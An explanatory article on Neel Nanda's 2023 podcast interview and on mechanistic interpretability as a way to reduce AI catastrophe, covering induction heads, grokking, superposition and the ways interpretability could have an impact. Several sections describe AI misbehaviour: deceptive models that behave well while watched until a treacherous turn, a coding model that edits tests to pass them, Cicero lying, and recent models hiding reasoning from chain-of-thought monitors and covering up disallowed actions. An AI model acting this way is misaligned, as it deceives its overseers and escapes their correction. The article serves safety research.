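# Neel Nanda on avoiding AI catastrophe through interpretability: the Future of Life Institute Podcast interview of February 2023

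## The interview and the problem it addresses

*Neel Nanda on Avoiding an AI Catastrophe with Mechanistic Interpretability* is an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast, which the institute released on 16 February 2023. Metacast lists it as 1 hour 2 minutes long. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change. The host, Gus Docker, interviews Neel Nanda, who studies the insides of neural networks, the kind of program that underlies ChatGPT and most other current AI. They discuss whether people can work out what such a program is doing internally, and whether that would make an AI disaster less likely.

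Nearly every chapter heading is a question. Docker and Nanda begin with how early the field is, why anyone should care about it and what successes it has had. They then discuss how promising it is, in the longest chapter at almost fifteen minutes, and briefly consider whether machine learning is analogous to evolution. Later chapters cover how the research makes AI safer, whether it helps people control AI, whether AI models will resist interpretation, whether the work is fast enough and whether it gives a general understanding. The last chapter is for listeners who want to help. Going by the timestamps, the pair spent about 35 minutes on the field's successes, promise and speed, and about seven on how it would make AI safer or easier to control.

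Docker had already interviewed Nanda once, in *Neel Nanda on What is Going on Inside Neural Networks*, which came out on 9 February 2023. They discussed how Nanda came to work on AI safety, how closely neural networks resemble brains, whether to think of them as alien beings, and whether they could help people discover new physics.

The institute has not published a transcript of either conversation; both pages show "Coming soon" instead. The fullest written record of Nanda's views that month is the transcript of his long interview with Daniel Filan, published on 4 February 2023 by AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. His earlier essays *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* (2021) and *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022) give the wider views on AI risk behind the interview.

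### Nanda in early 2023

The institute describes Nanda as "an independent AI safety researcher", though this was about to change. Filan's fuller introduction on AXRP explains that Nanda had graduated from Cambridge, done several research internships and worked at the AI company Anthropic with Chris Olah, who had led much of the early work on reverse-engineering networks. Nanda would be joining the language model interpretability team at DeepMind around the time the AXRP interview came out.

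Nanda describes the route there as anxious. In the last year of his degree, he began to seriously consider AI safety alongside quantitative finance, which he calls "a safe, easy, default path". After graduating, he spent a year on three consecutive internships: theoretical safety work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, work on fairness and bias at DeepMind, and interpretability at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He could still go into finance if none of it worked out. He received several offers and chose Anthropic without being sure it was the best.

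Nanda joined DeepMind expecting to do research rather than manage. He later told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the team's lead stepped down a few months after Nanda arrived, and Nanda ended up in the role. He now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and on his *About Me* page he gives the main goal of the work as "reducing existential risk from AI". He has less faith in complete reverse-engineering than he had in 2023. According to his profile at MATS, a research training programme, this change came in mid-2024.

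### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, together with fixed arithmetic for combining them with an input to get an output. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Nobody chooses their values. They start out random, and a procedure called stochastic gradient descent feeds the network some examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right ones, shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats with more examples. GPT-3's examples were stretches of text, and its task was to predict the next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. Engineers choose the task, the data and the layout of the network, but they don't write the method the finished network uses to do the task, and the training procedure leaves no description of it.

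Training adjusts a network based only on its outputs. If two networks would give equally good answers on the training examples, the error measure does not favour the one that works the way its makers imagined. For example, a model that learns to write software, and scores well whenever its code passes a set of tests, might come to aim at writing working software or at passing the tests by any means. While the tests are good and cheating is difficult, both versions behave the same, and someone who only watches the model cannot tell which one they have. They behave differently once the model finds a way to edit the tests. The version that aims at passing tests is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal other than the one its makers or users intended.

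Nanda's overview uses evolution to illustrate how a process can select hard for one thing and produce creatures that want another. Natural selection favoured organisms that reproduced well, and it produced humans, who want food, status and pleasure. Pursuing those things led to children in the ancestral environment, but people today still pursue them while using birth control. The analogy doesn't show how often gradient descent has a similar result, and Nanda claimed only that developers have no guarantee that the network's goal is the one they had in mind.

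Thorough testing might reveal a model that behaves oddly in new surroundings. A deceptive model, meaning a misaligned one that behaves well when observed because this serves its own goals, would be harder to find. If a model has a goal its makers would dislike, and can work out that they will retrain it or switch it off if they notice, then its best strategy for the time being is to behave well. It will pass the same tests as an aligned model. More tests of the same kind don't help unless the testers can convince the model that nobody is testing it. Nanda's overview uses the established term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system has enough power to stop pretending.

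To be deceptive in this way, a model needs a goal beyond its immediate task, some understanding that it is in training, and the ability to plan around that. These requirements are demanding, but a system able to do difficult work in the world would arguably need most of this knowledge anyway. Neither point settles how likely a deceptive model is, and in early 2023 nobody had a way to measure it.

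### Recovering the source code

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained neural network's internal numbers to work out which algorithms it has learned. On AXRP, Nanda compared the network's parameters to a compiled computer program. A programmer writes source code, which has named quantities and steps a person can follow. A compiler turns it into a binary, machine instructions that a computer can run but a person can barely read. With patience, someone who has only the binary can still recognise parts of it, such as a loop or a sorting routine, and eventually write source code that does the same job.

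Nanda set an ambitious goal of understanding "the internal cognition of the system", by which he meant the actual steps between input and output. He wanted to be able to do this for a single finished network, even if it took a lot of time and effort.

The comparison can make interpretability look easier than it is, because a person wrote the source code behind a binary, so a readable version certainly existed, whereas nobody wrote source code for a network. In the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) gave the field's core hypothesis, which is that models learn algorithms humans can comprehend because that structure is useful for predicting the next token, but training does not reward making them legible. Where the hypothesis fails, more work will not uncover a readable algorithm. Researchers still disagree about how readable networks are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already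 Clean'* (2026) covers a public argument from October 2026 in which Nick Cammarata of Goodfire held that most neurons are readable and Nanda replied that this stretched the word too far.

A language model's input and output are both text, which people can read. Between them are layers of numbers, and someone who finds an 8.7 there (Filan's example) has no idea what it means. So in practice a researcher starts at the input or the output, looks at the calculations right next to it, and works inwards, trying to explain at each stage what the numbers stand for.

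A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is French", that a network represents internally. The activity of one layer at one moment might be a list of 4,000 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions. Nanda thought that networks generally represent features as directions in this space. How strongly a feature is present is how far the point lies along the feature's direction. For activity **x** and a direction **d** of length one, this is the dot product **x** · **d**.

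A circuit is a group of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable computation. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of a language model completing "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". The model receives the name in four pieces: "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower". Nanda predicted that some parts of the network copy the earlier pieces to the position of "Tower", where neurons respond to the complete sequence by switching on a feature for "Paris". Later parts would then carry this feature to the end of the sentence, where it would determine the next word. The parts that turn the four pieces into "this is the Eiffel Tower" would be one circuit. David Bau and Kevin Meng had found fairly suggestive evidence of how the information travels through the model, but Nanda's account of the lookup itself was an informed guess.

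### The case for concern

When Filan asked what the point of this work was, Nanda said first that it was fun. More seriously, he argued that people are going to build programs at least as intelligent as humans, and that it will plausibly be hard to tell why such a program behaves as it does. It might be aligned, it might have learned to deceive or to exploit flaws in its training, or it might be trying to be aligned but have mislearned something. Mechanistic interpretability may not be the only way to find out, but he thought it worth attempting because it promises more rigour than most approaches.

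Nanda believed partly on trust that human-level AI is coming. In the 2022 essay, he describes starting from a simple thought (nature produced intelligence, so people can too) and arriving at an estimate of roughly 30 years. The estimate came from biological anchors, a method that uses the size of the human brain to judge how much computing power a human-level system would need. Nanda thought computing power was the bottleneck because of some rough arguments about trends, and because many smart people thought so. He also lists the claims behind his concern about AI's dangers that he was still taking from others: that human-level AI will arrive at all, that it will come from deep learning, that networks can develop goals of their own, and that having goals gives a system a reason to seek power.

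After more than a year of full-time safety research, Nanda was "still very confused". He noted that most of the world considered AI safety nonsense, and thought this worth taking seriously. He went ahead because one can make the best bet given what one knows now and change course later. That is a reasonable way to choose a job, but it adds no evidence that concerns about AI safety are justified. The essay also describes a risk of relying on one another's judgement in a small field. For example, Bob doubts Alice's view but becomes more confident in it when he sees that a second person shares it, even though that person got it from Alice.

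On AXRP, Nanda gave a recent example of how outputs can mislead. Researchers at Meta had built Cicero, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances and then often betray them. Its developers described it as honest and cooperative, but Nanda said it "blatantly lies and manipulates people". Filan pointed out, partly in its defence, that the developers were using a definition under which a statement is not a lie if the program believes it at that moment. Under any definition, a message proposing a joint invasion of Germany looks the same whether or not the sender will follow through, so a person who reads only the messages may be unable to tell which is the case. To really understand the computation behind the message, a person would have to find the sender's plan.

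A game built around betrayal is weak evidence about AI in general, but better evidence has since appeared. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought, the text a language model writes before its answer. Lindsey adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also refers to AI systems that directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. These are only the incidents that people caught, and they make it hard to treat misleading behaviour as hypothetical. However, they don't show a model that is deceptive in the full sense, one that behaves well to serve a lasting goal.

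Nanda based the argument on several accounts of how a catastrophe could happen. The 2021 overview describes an AI that appears cooperative until it can seize power. It also describes a slower failure, credited to Paul Christiano, in which developers train AI on what is easy to measure, such as GDP instead of human prosperity, and society comes to depend on systems that pursue the wrong goal. A third account, from Andrew Critch, is a failure of coordination in which many groups hold powerful AI at once and existing institutions cannot cope. A commenter named Mauricio objected that Christiano's scenario is a version of the power-seizing one, since a capable system with the wrong goal would also have reason to deceive anyone likely to correct it. If that is right, most of the danger involves deception, and the ability to detect it matters even more than the overview implies.

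In the overview, Nanda lists interpretability under "robustly good approaches", meaning work supported by many rough arguments, so that the case for it survives if one of them is wrong. (He later compiled a long list of such arguments.) He added that, despite the label, the downsides could still outweigh the benefits. He also observed that work of this kind often rests on an unstated assumption that a network can be understood. By February 2023 he had some evidence for that assumption, most of it from small models: induction heads (circuits that continue repeated text) and a one-layer network whose method of doing modular addition he had worked out while studying a puzzle known as grokking.

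## What had been reverse-engineered, and whether it generalises

By early 2023, researchers had recovered only a handful of algorithms from language models. When Filan asked on AXRP which kinds of thinking the field understood, Nanda said it was good with the start and end of a network and bad with the middle. He then doubted even that, since researchers were "just kind of bad at everything". He was more confident that they understood attention heads much better than neurons. In transformers, the design behind GPT-3 and nearly all other language models, attention heads move information from one place in the text to another, and neurons process it once it arrives.

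A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds its results to that list. When an attention head works on a token, it gives a weight to that token and to each earlier token, and the weights add up to 1. It then copies information from those tokens' lists in proportion to the weights. Attention heads were the easier place to start because anyone can print the weights and see which tokens a head draws on.

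Attention weights can still mislead. An earlier head may have moved information from another token onto "mat", so a later head that attends to "mat" isn't necessarily using anything about mats. A head with nothing to contribute will often put its weight on the first token, so someone studying "The cat sat on the mat" might wrongly conclude that "The" is very important.

### Induction heads

Text often repeats itself. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a document and the latest token is "Harry", then "Potter" is a good guess for the next one. Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic worked out how a small transformer makes this guess, using two heads in different layers:

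1. A previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. The list of numbers for "Potter" now includes the fact that "Harry" came just before.
2. When the model reaches "Harry" again, an induction head in a later layer searches for a token that followed "Harry". It finds "Potter" and copies it forward, which raises the score for "Potter" as the next token.

The induction head can only search for labels that the previous-token head has already written, so a single-layer model cannot do this. The method also works for a name that never appeared in training, because it depends only on the name being repeated.

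The Anthropic team found the circuit in two-layer models with attention heads but no neurons. They then found induction heads in every transformer they examined, the largest of which had about 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth the size of GPT-3. Nanda later found some in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. These findings were the best evidence at the time that a discovery in a tiny model could hold in a large one.

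Induction heads also seemed to explain in-context learning, a language model's ability to use text from page 2 of a document to predict what comes after page 10. The team measured this ability by comparing predictions early and late in a text. During training, models became good at it in the same short period that induction heads formed. The timing could have been a coincidence, but the team also took models whose design prevented them from forming induction heads and made a small change that allowed it. These models then became good at in-context learning too.

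However, people use the name "induction head" both for a head that follows the algorithm above and for any head that continues repeated text. Nanda acknowledged that these might not be quite the same thing. In large models, the evidence is stronger for the behaviour than for the exact steps behind it. Even in small models, the heads also do other, messier things.

Other work on attention heads showed that a reasonable test can easily give the wrong answer. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, picks the right name to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom thanked". The researchers found a head that strongly raised the score of the correct name. But when they deleted it, the model did about as well as before, because a head in the next layer took over. Someone who relied on deletion would have concluded that the original head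 didn't matter.

Nanda had more faith in activation patching. A researcher runs the model on a sentence about the Colosseum, but replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Most replacements make no difference. If one changes the answer from Rome to Paris, that value must carry the information that distinguishes the two buildings.

### Adding on a circle

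Nanda's own project at the time explained a much simpler network much more completely. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (January 2023), which he wrote with Lawrence Chan, Tom Lieberum, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt, is about addition modulo 113, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 = 37.

Nanda trained a one-layer transformer on about a third of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training sum right and nearly all the test sums wrong, so it had evidently memorised the answers. After much more training on the same sums, it suddenly became good at the test sums too. OpenAI researchers had discovered this effect a year earlier and called it grokking.

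The algorithm inside turned out to treat numbers as rotations. Adding 100 and 50 means turning 100/113 of the way round a circle, then another 50/113, which comes to one full turn plus 37/113. For a few frequencies *k*, the network represents each input by the sine and cosine of its angle. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/113, it can then combine the inputs *a* and *b* with an identity from school trigonometry:

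cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

A similar identity gives the sine. The network uses both to compare the sum with every possible answer *c*, and the answer's score is, up to the weight on each frequency:

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

For 100 + 50 and *c* = 37, the bracket is 113, so each term is cos(2π*k*), which equals 1. No term can exceed 1, so no other answer can score higher. A single frequency would be enough in principle, but the margins would be tiny. The table uses two frequencies, chosen here for illustration, to show how they separate the candidates.

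| Candidate *c* | Term for *k* = 1 | Term for *k* = 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| 38 | 0.998 | −0.097 | 0.90 |
| 41 | 0.975 | 0.925 | 1.90 |
| 101 | −0.914 | 0.998 | 0.08 |

With only the frequency *k* = 1, 38 scores almost as high as the right answer, and with only *k* = 30, 101 does. Using both frequencies rules out 38 and 101, but 41 still scores close to the right answer. Adding more frequencies widens the gap.

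It would be easy to see a pattern like this in a network that was doing something else. Nanda's first clue was that the numbers the network used to represent its inputs rose and fell in regular waves. A Fourier transform, which splits a signal into waves of different frequencies, showed that the trained network used very few frequencies. Nanda then deleted everything that should be irrelevant if his account of the algorithm was right. Performance could improve, which would be strange if the network depended on some other method. He still described the account as having "caveats and holes".

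Knowing the algorithm let Nanda look for it in earlier versions of the same network, and the sudden change turned out to have a gradual cause. Training went through three phases:

- **Memorisation.** The network stored the answers to the training sums.
- **Circuit formation.** The trigonometric algorithm slowly took over from the stored answers, while accuracy on the training sums stayed perfect. Test results remained poor because the memorised part produced bad answers to unfamiliar sums and drowned out the good ones.
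- **Cleanup.** Training included weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Once the general algorithm worked well, the stored answers were no longer worth the penalty, and the network lost them. Only then did test results jump.

Nanda took this as a proof of concept for measuring an ability before it shows up in behaviour. It is limited evidence about frontier models, because modular addition has an exact solution that fits on one line, and Nanda could check the network on every possible input. Nobody can check a language model on every input, and nobody knows whether the way it writes an essay has a comparably short description.

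### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

To extend this kind of explanation to frontier models, researchers would have to make sense of their neurons. A layer with 4,000 neurons would be fairly easy to read if each one stood for a single feature. That often seemed to be true in image models, but it often wasn't in language models. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study Nanda described on AXRP, found that the same neuron could appear to respond to dates and facts when tested on Wikipedia, and to song lyrics when tested on other text.

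The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Suppose two features have directions of length one with a dot product of 0.1. If they are present at strengths 5 and 3, measuring along the direction of the stronger one gives 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.3 instead of 5. This small error grows when many features are present at once. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* explains that a network can overlap features without losing performance if each is rarely active. For example, most text is not in French, so a feature for French seldom interferes with others.

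Representing features as overlapping directions would be efficient for the network but, as Nanda put it, "really annoying" for researchers, since each neuron would help represent many unrelated features. He thought it plausible that models do some of their thinking in single neurons and some in overlapping directions.

A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a second network, which takes the activity **x** of one layer and turns it into a much longer list **h**, then tries to rebuild **x** from that list. In the standard version, its training minimises

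‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σᵢ *h*ᵢ

where **x̂** is the rebuilt activity and no entry of **h** can be negative. The squared term rewards an accurate copy. The sum, with a weight λ that the researcher picks, penalises activity in the list, so most entries end up at zero. Ideally each remaining entry corresponds to one feature, and a researcher can name it by reading the passages that activate it. Nobody has to say in advance which features to look for.

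A probe is a much simpler tool for cases where someone already knows what to look for. To detect harmful requests, a researcher collects examples, labels them harmful or harmless, and records the model's activity **x** on each. Training then finds a direction **w** and a constant *b* such that **w** · **x** + *b* tends to be positive for the harmful requests.

In March 2025, Nanda's team at DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. The team tested whether features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training examples. Ordinary probes did better, and the team gave SAE research a lower priority. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast episode with Myra Deng and Mark Bissell of the interpretability company Goodfire, also covers cases in which practitioners found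 that SAEs did worse than classifiers trained on raw activity at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal information.

The comparison favours probes in one respect, because they are trained on labelled examples of the property being tested. But if a sparse autoencoder had recovered the features a model really uses, a few of them should have been enough to express something as important as harmful intent. The result is therefore strong evidence that the sparse autoencoders of the time had not recovered those features. It is much weaker evidence against the model having readable features at all, and a probe is little use to someone who has no labelled examples of the thing they are worried about.

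### The dispute over readable neurons

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped establish the case for superposition, argued that the field had been wrong to give up on neurons. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the question because it sells interpretability. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, it has also discussed an acquisition or partnership with OpenAI, whose chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

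Cammarata's essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), starts with the old evidence from InceptionV1, an image model. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which seemed unrelated. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's article on the dispute. In another standard example, a car feature seemed to be spread across several dog neurons and recovered later. Cammarata found that nothing later in the network uses that combination, and he knows of no second published example. He also retrained the model with ordinary improvements to its design. In the last layer, 99 to 100% of the new model's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none of the original's.

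The claim about language models is more surprising. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, Goodfire counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, as two "poles". It estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata warns that these figures depend on the threshold for weak activity and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

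Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has results that are easier to check. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron studied. Given the description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activity with activity simulated from its description, they undid 73% of the reversible damage caused by removing the neuron.

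Comparison with random text is an easy test, since even a description as vague as "something about ships" would do well. The simulation is a harder test, though it covers only strong activity. Tigges and colleagues argue that this activity matters most, and they accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions. Their use of agents fits Nanda's 2023 prediction that people would most likely reverse-engineer a frontier model only once AI systems could do much of the work.

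According to *Media Monitor*, Nanda objected to the word "readable" and found the work interesting, but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a top model works.

Hilton's 0.01% and Goodfire's 90% can both be right because they measure different things. In Nanda's comparison with a compiled program, Goodfire has evidence that most of the variables have sensible names. Recovering the source code also requires finding the steps that connect those variables, and there may be an enormous number of steps. Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

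Later work supports parts of both positions. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it added "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons mostly stood for related concepts, so a person could interpret them, but would have to interpret many to explain one fact.

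Following a computation also means examining more neurons in a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model and reports a similar test on 23 open ones. In Google's Gemma 3 family, keeping the rise in error to 2.9% or less takes 37.9% of the neurons for each token in the smallest model and 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that it needs about twenty times as many per token, and the number matters more than the share to someone examining them.

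Probes also still have an advantage over readable neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons beat keyword search at detecting harmful text but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders had disappointed Nanda's team on the same kind of test. On this evidence, Nanda's reaction seems about right. Neurons are a better place to look than most researchers believed in 2023, but nobody has yet used them to explain a whole frontier model the way Nanda explained modular addition.

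### Leftovers from training

Nanda's 2021 overview made a comparison with evolution about goals, but the comparison can also be made about structure. Evolution leaves animals with organs that their ancestors needed but they don't. On AXRP, Nanda said he expected networks to contain similar leftovers, parts that were useful early in training but that a better algorithm later replaced. He knew of no concrete example, though he would have been "very surprised" if there were none. The modular addition network, whose training penalised unneeded parameters, had lost its memorised answers by the end.

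Cammarata's essay gives an example of history helping in a different way. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated, but watching it during training would show how one led to another.

Nanda kept to this view in his later interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that people grow AI models rather than design them. But the comparison has limits when used to explain circuits by natural selection. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) set out to treat circuits as the things that survive or die out during training, but came to think that this took for granted the most confusing part, which is what counts as a circuit.

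## How understanding a model could prevent a catastrophe

Explaining how a network works makes people safer only if someone acts on the explanation. A theory of impact is an account of how a line of research would reduce a risk. While working at Anthropic, Nanda collected the theories he had heard for interpretability in *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). He spent one to three hours on the list and admitted that many of the arguments overlap. A small discussion group then rated 19 of them out of ten. The table sorts 18 of these by what has to be true for them to work, with the group's ranking in brackets.

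| What has to be true | Arguments |
|---|---|
| People can examine a finished model well enough to decide whether to release it | Auditing for deception (2), auditing for any misalignment (3), training AI systems to interpret other AI systems (9) |
| Explanations help researchers to find and fix problems | Force-multiplier for alignment research (1), predicting future systems (7), forecasting sudden jumps (11), a field that understands its failures (14), understanding is bound to help somehow (15) |
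| Findings persuade people who doubt the danger | Evidence for or against specific threats, which might support a slowdown (4), making ignorance obvious (16) |
| Developers can use what they see to change what a model learns | Checking each step when AI helps to train AI (5), intervening during training (6), better human feedback (8), auditing a training run (10), building the tools into the training objective (13) |
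| Companies and governments trust the tools enough to rely on them | Norms (12), regulation (18), cooperation between rival developers (19) |

The remaining argument, "microscope AI", came 17th. People would train a system on a hard task, study how it does the task, and then do the task themselves, so nobody would have to deploy the system.

Nanda warned that the ratings were "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and that nobody should expect the participants to stand by them. Researchers cannot carry out the two lowest-rated arguments alone, because regulators or rival companies would have to rely on the tools. Participants disagreed more about general auditing than about any other highly rated argument.

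### What the arguments need

Auditing means examining a trained model for misalignment before deciding whether to deploy it. Nanda called this a "Mulligan", golfers' slang for a free second shot. The argument has four premises:

1. Some misaligned models will pass every test of their behaviour.
2. The misalignment leaves traces inside the model that an auditor could recognise.
3. The auditor finds those traces before release.
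4. The developer then holds the model back, and can repair it or train a better one.

Auditing only for deception depends less on the second and third premises. Nanda thought people might do it by identifying circuits in random parts of a model, so he saw it as a plan in case interpretability proved harder than he hoped. The fourth premise is mostly outside researchers' control. Holding a model back achieves little if a competitor releases a similar one, and a developer who retrains without knowing what went wrong may get the same fault again.

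Nanda thought a slow or incomplete audit could still be useful. On AXRP, he said it would be "reasonably useful, not incredibly useful" if a large team could spend two years looking for misalignment in one system. It would be better to get a reasonable idea in a day of whether a model is deceptive, and better still to have automated checks that alignment researchers could run on their own techniques.

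In the force-multiplier argument, a researcher has a new technique for making models behave well, but the model still gives some bad answers, and several explanations fit them. If the researcher can use interpretability to find the right explanation, the next attempt will be better informed. This takes only a partial understanding of the model, and nobody has to certify that it is safe, which may be why the argument came first. But when Filan asked Nanda to compare a general science of deep learning with the ability to check a particular model, Nanda found the second somewhat more compelling. He wasn't sure the general science would reduce existential risk, and said it could even increase it.

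The argument from evidence assumes that many people who build AI doubt a model would deceive them, that a researcher could catch a model deceiving people in a subtle way, and that the doubters would accept the demonstration and become more cautious. Nanda imagined showing every leading company an early, clearly deceptive system along with the tool that exposed it. But assessing an account of a model's internal activity takes expertise, whereas anyone can understand a report that an AI system broke into a computer. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

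Developers usually train a model by rewarding answers that people like. If they could also see why the model gave an answer, they could reward it for doing the right thing for the right reason. They could also stop a training run early, before the model was capable enough to hide anything and before they had spent most of the money. Both uses require interpretability tools to stay accurate when training gives the model a reason to look good when examined with them. Nanda doubted that they would, but others in the group did not share his doubt.

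Regulation needs tools that give the same result whoever uses them. Otherwise, a company could choose whichever method its model would pass. Cooperation between rivals needs such tools too, and companies would also have to let competitors examine systems they normally keep secret.

### Reading a plan and changing it

Docker also asked whether interpretability helps people control AI. Someone might know exactly what a model is about to do but have no way to change it. Steering tries to change a model's behaviour in a chosen direction by adding numbers to its internal activity while it runs.

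In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) read and steered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to turn the activity **x** of one layer into a few paragraphs of English, and a second copy to rebuild **x** from the English. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewarded accurate reconstruction, so the first copy did well only if its text contained enough information about **x**.

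The researchers then gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the text already mentioned a rabbit. To check that this reflected a real plan, they edited the text, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into numbers and took the difference between them, scaled to a direction **d** of length one. At the end of the first line only, they replaced the model's activity with

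**x** + α‖**x**‖**d**

where α sets the strength of the push. When it was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

The researchers could read the plan well enough to predict the rhyme, but steering the model to a different one worked only about half the time, and some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". These results are good evidence that the text described something the model was using, but such unreliable steering would be a poor safeguard against a dangerous plan.

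### Helping to build it faster

If people understood networks as well as Nanda hoped, they could presumably use that understanding to make AI more capable. When Filan raised this worry, Nanda called it "by far my strongest guess" for how his work might do more harm than good.

Nanda gave the example of S4, an architecture meant to compete with transformers at keeping track of distant parts of a text. A recent paper on S4 had compared it with induction heads, and it sounded to Nanda as if his team's research might have inspired the design. He didn't know whether S4 was any good, but this was the kind of thing he feared.

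Nanda's rule of thumb for publishing was to worry most about work closely tied to improving frontier models, such as finding and fixing their faults. He worried less about explaining circuits in small models, developing techniques and learning general facts about deep learning. That work might help both safety and capabilities, but debugging the largest models seemed much more useful for improving them. The rule partly conflicts with auditing frontier models, since finding a fault in one is part of debugging it.

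Filan suggested scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, as a precedent. He thought that safety-minded researchers at OpenAI had done much of the early work, and that other people had mostly used it to train better models. Nanda thought scaling laws had plausibly been fairly harmful overall, but tentatively argued that the analogy was bad. A company trying to build human-level AI could immediately see how useful scaling laws were, because they made it less likely that a billion-dollar model would be a waste. They also did not show whether a model was aligned. He defended his own field with the broad intuition that people will be safer if they have some insight into these systems, but admitted that he had no confident answer.

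### Segerie's critique

The best-known criticism of the list is Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Segerie had taught interpretability and steered many students towards it, and had come to regret doing so. Segerie's central claim is that whatever someone wants to achieve with interpretability, they could probably achieve it better without it.

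On prediction, Segerie could think of no case in which researchers had explained a behavior before observing it. They noticed grokking by watching test results, for example, and only later explained the circuit behind it. Interpretability looked even less promising against deception. The researcher Evan Hubinger had described eight levels of interpretability, of which only the top two would help against deceptive models, and Segerie put the field at level two. Hubinger had also pointed out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when someone examines it. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a robot that cleans a factory has no plan for what to do in a jungle.

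Segerie also rejected listing all of a model's features and looking for dangerous ones. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* explains that a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that just recognises guns. Dangerous abilities such as hacking are also made of many ordinary parts, and removing those parts would make the model worse at everything else. Segerie preferred to monitor what models write while they reason, arguing that the first human-level systems would probably have to think in English to do anything as complicated as a takeover.

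Segerie also argued that interpretability was drawing people away from other safety work. Of 16 final projects at a 2023 training course in AI safety, 14 were on interpretability. Segerie wanted more of those people to work on governance, public demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and tests of dangerous capabilities.

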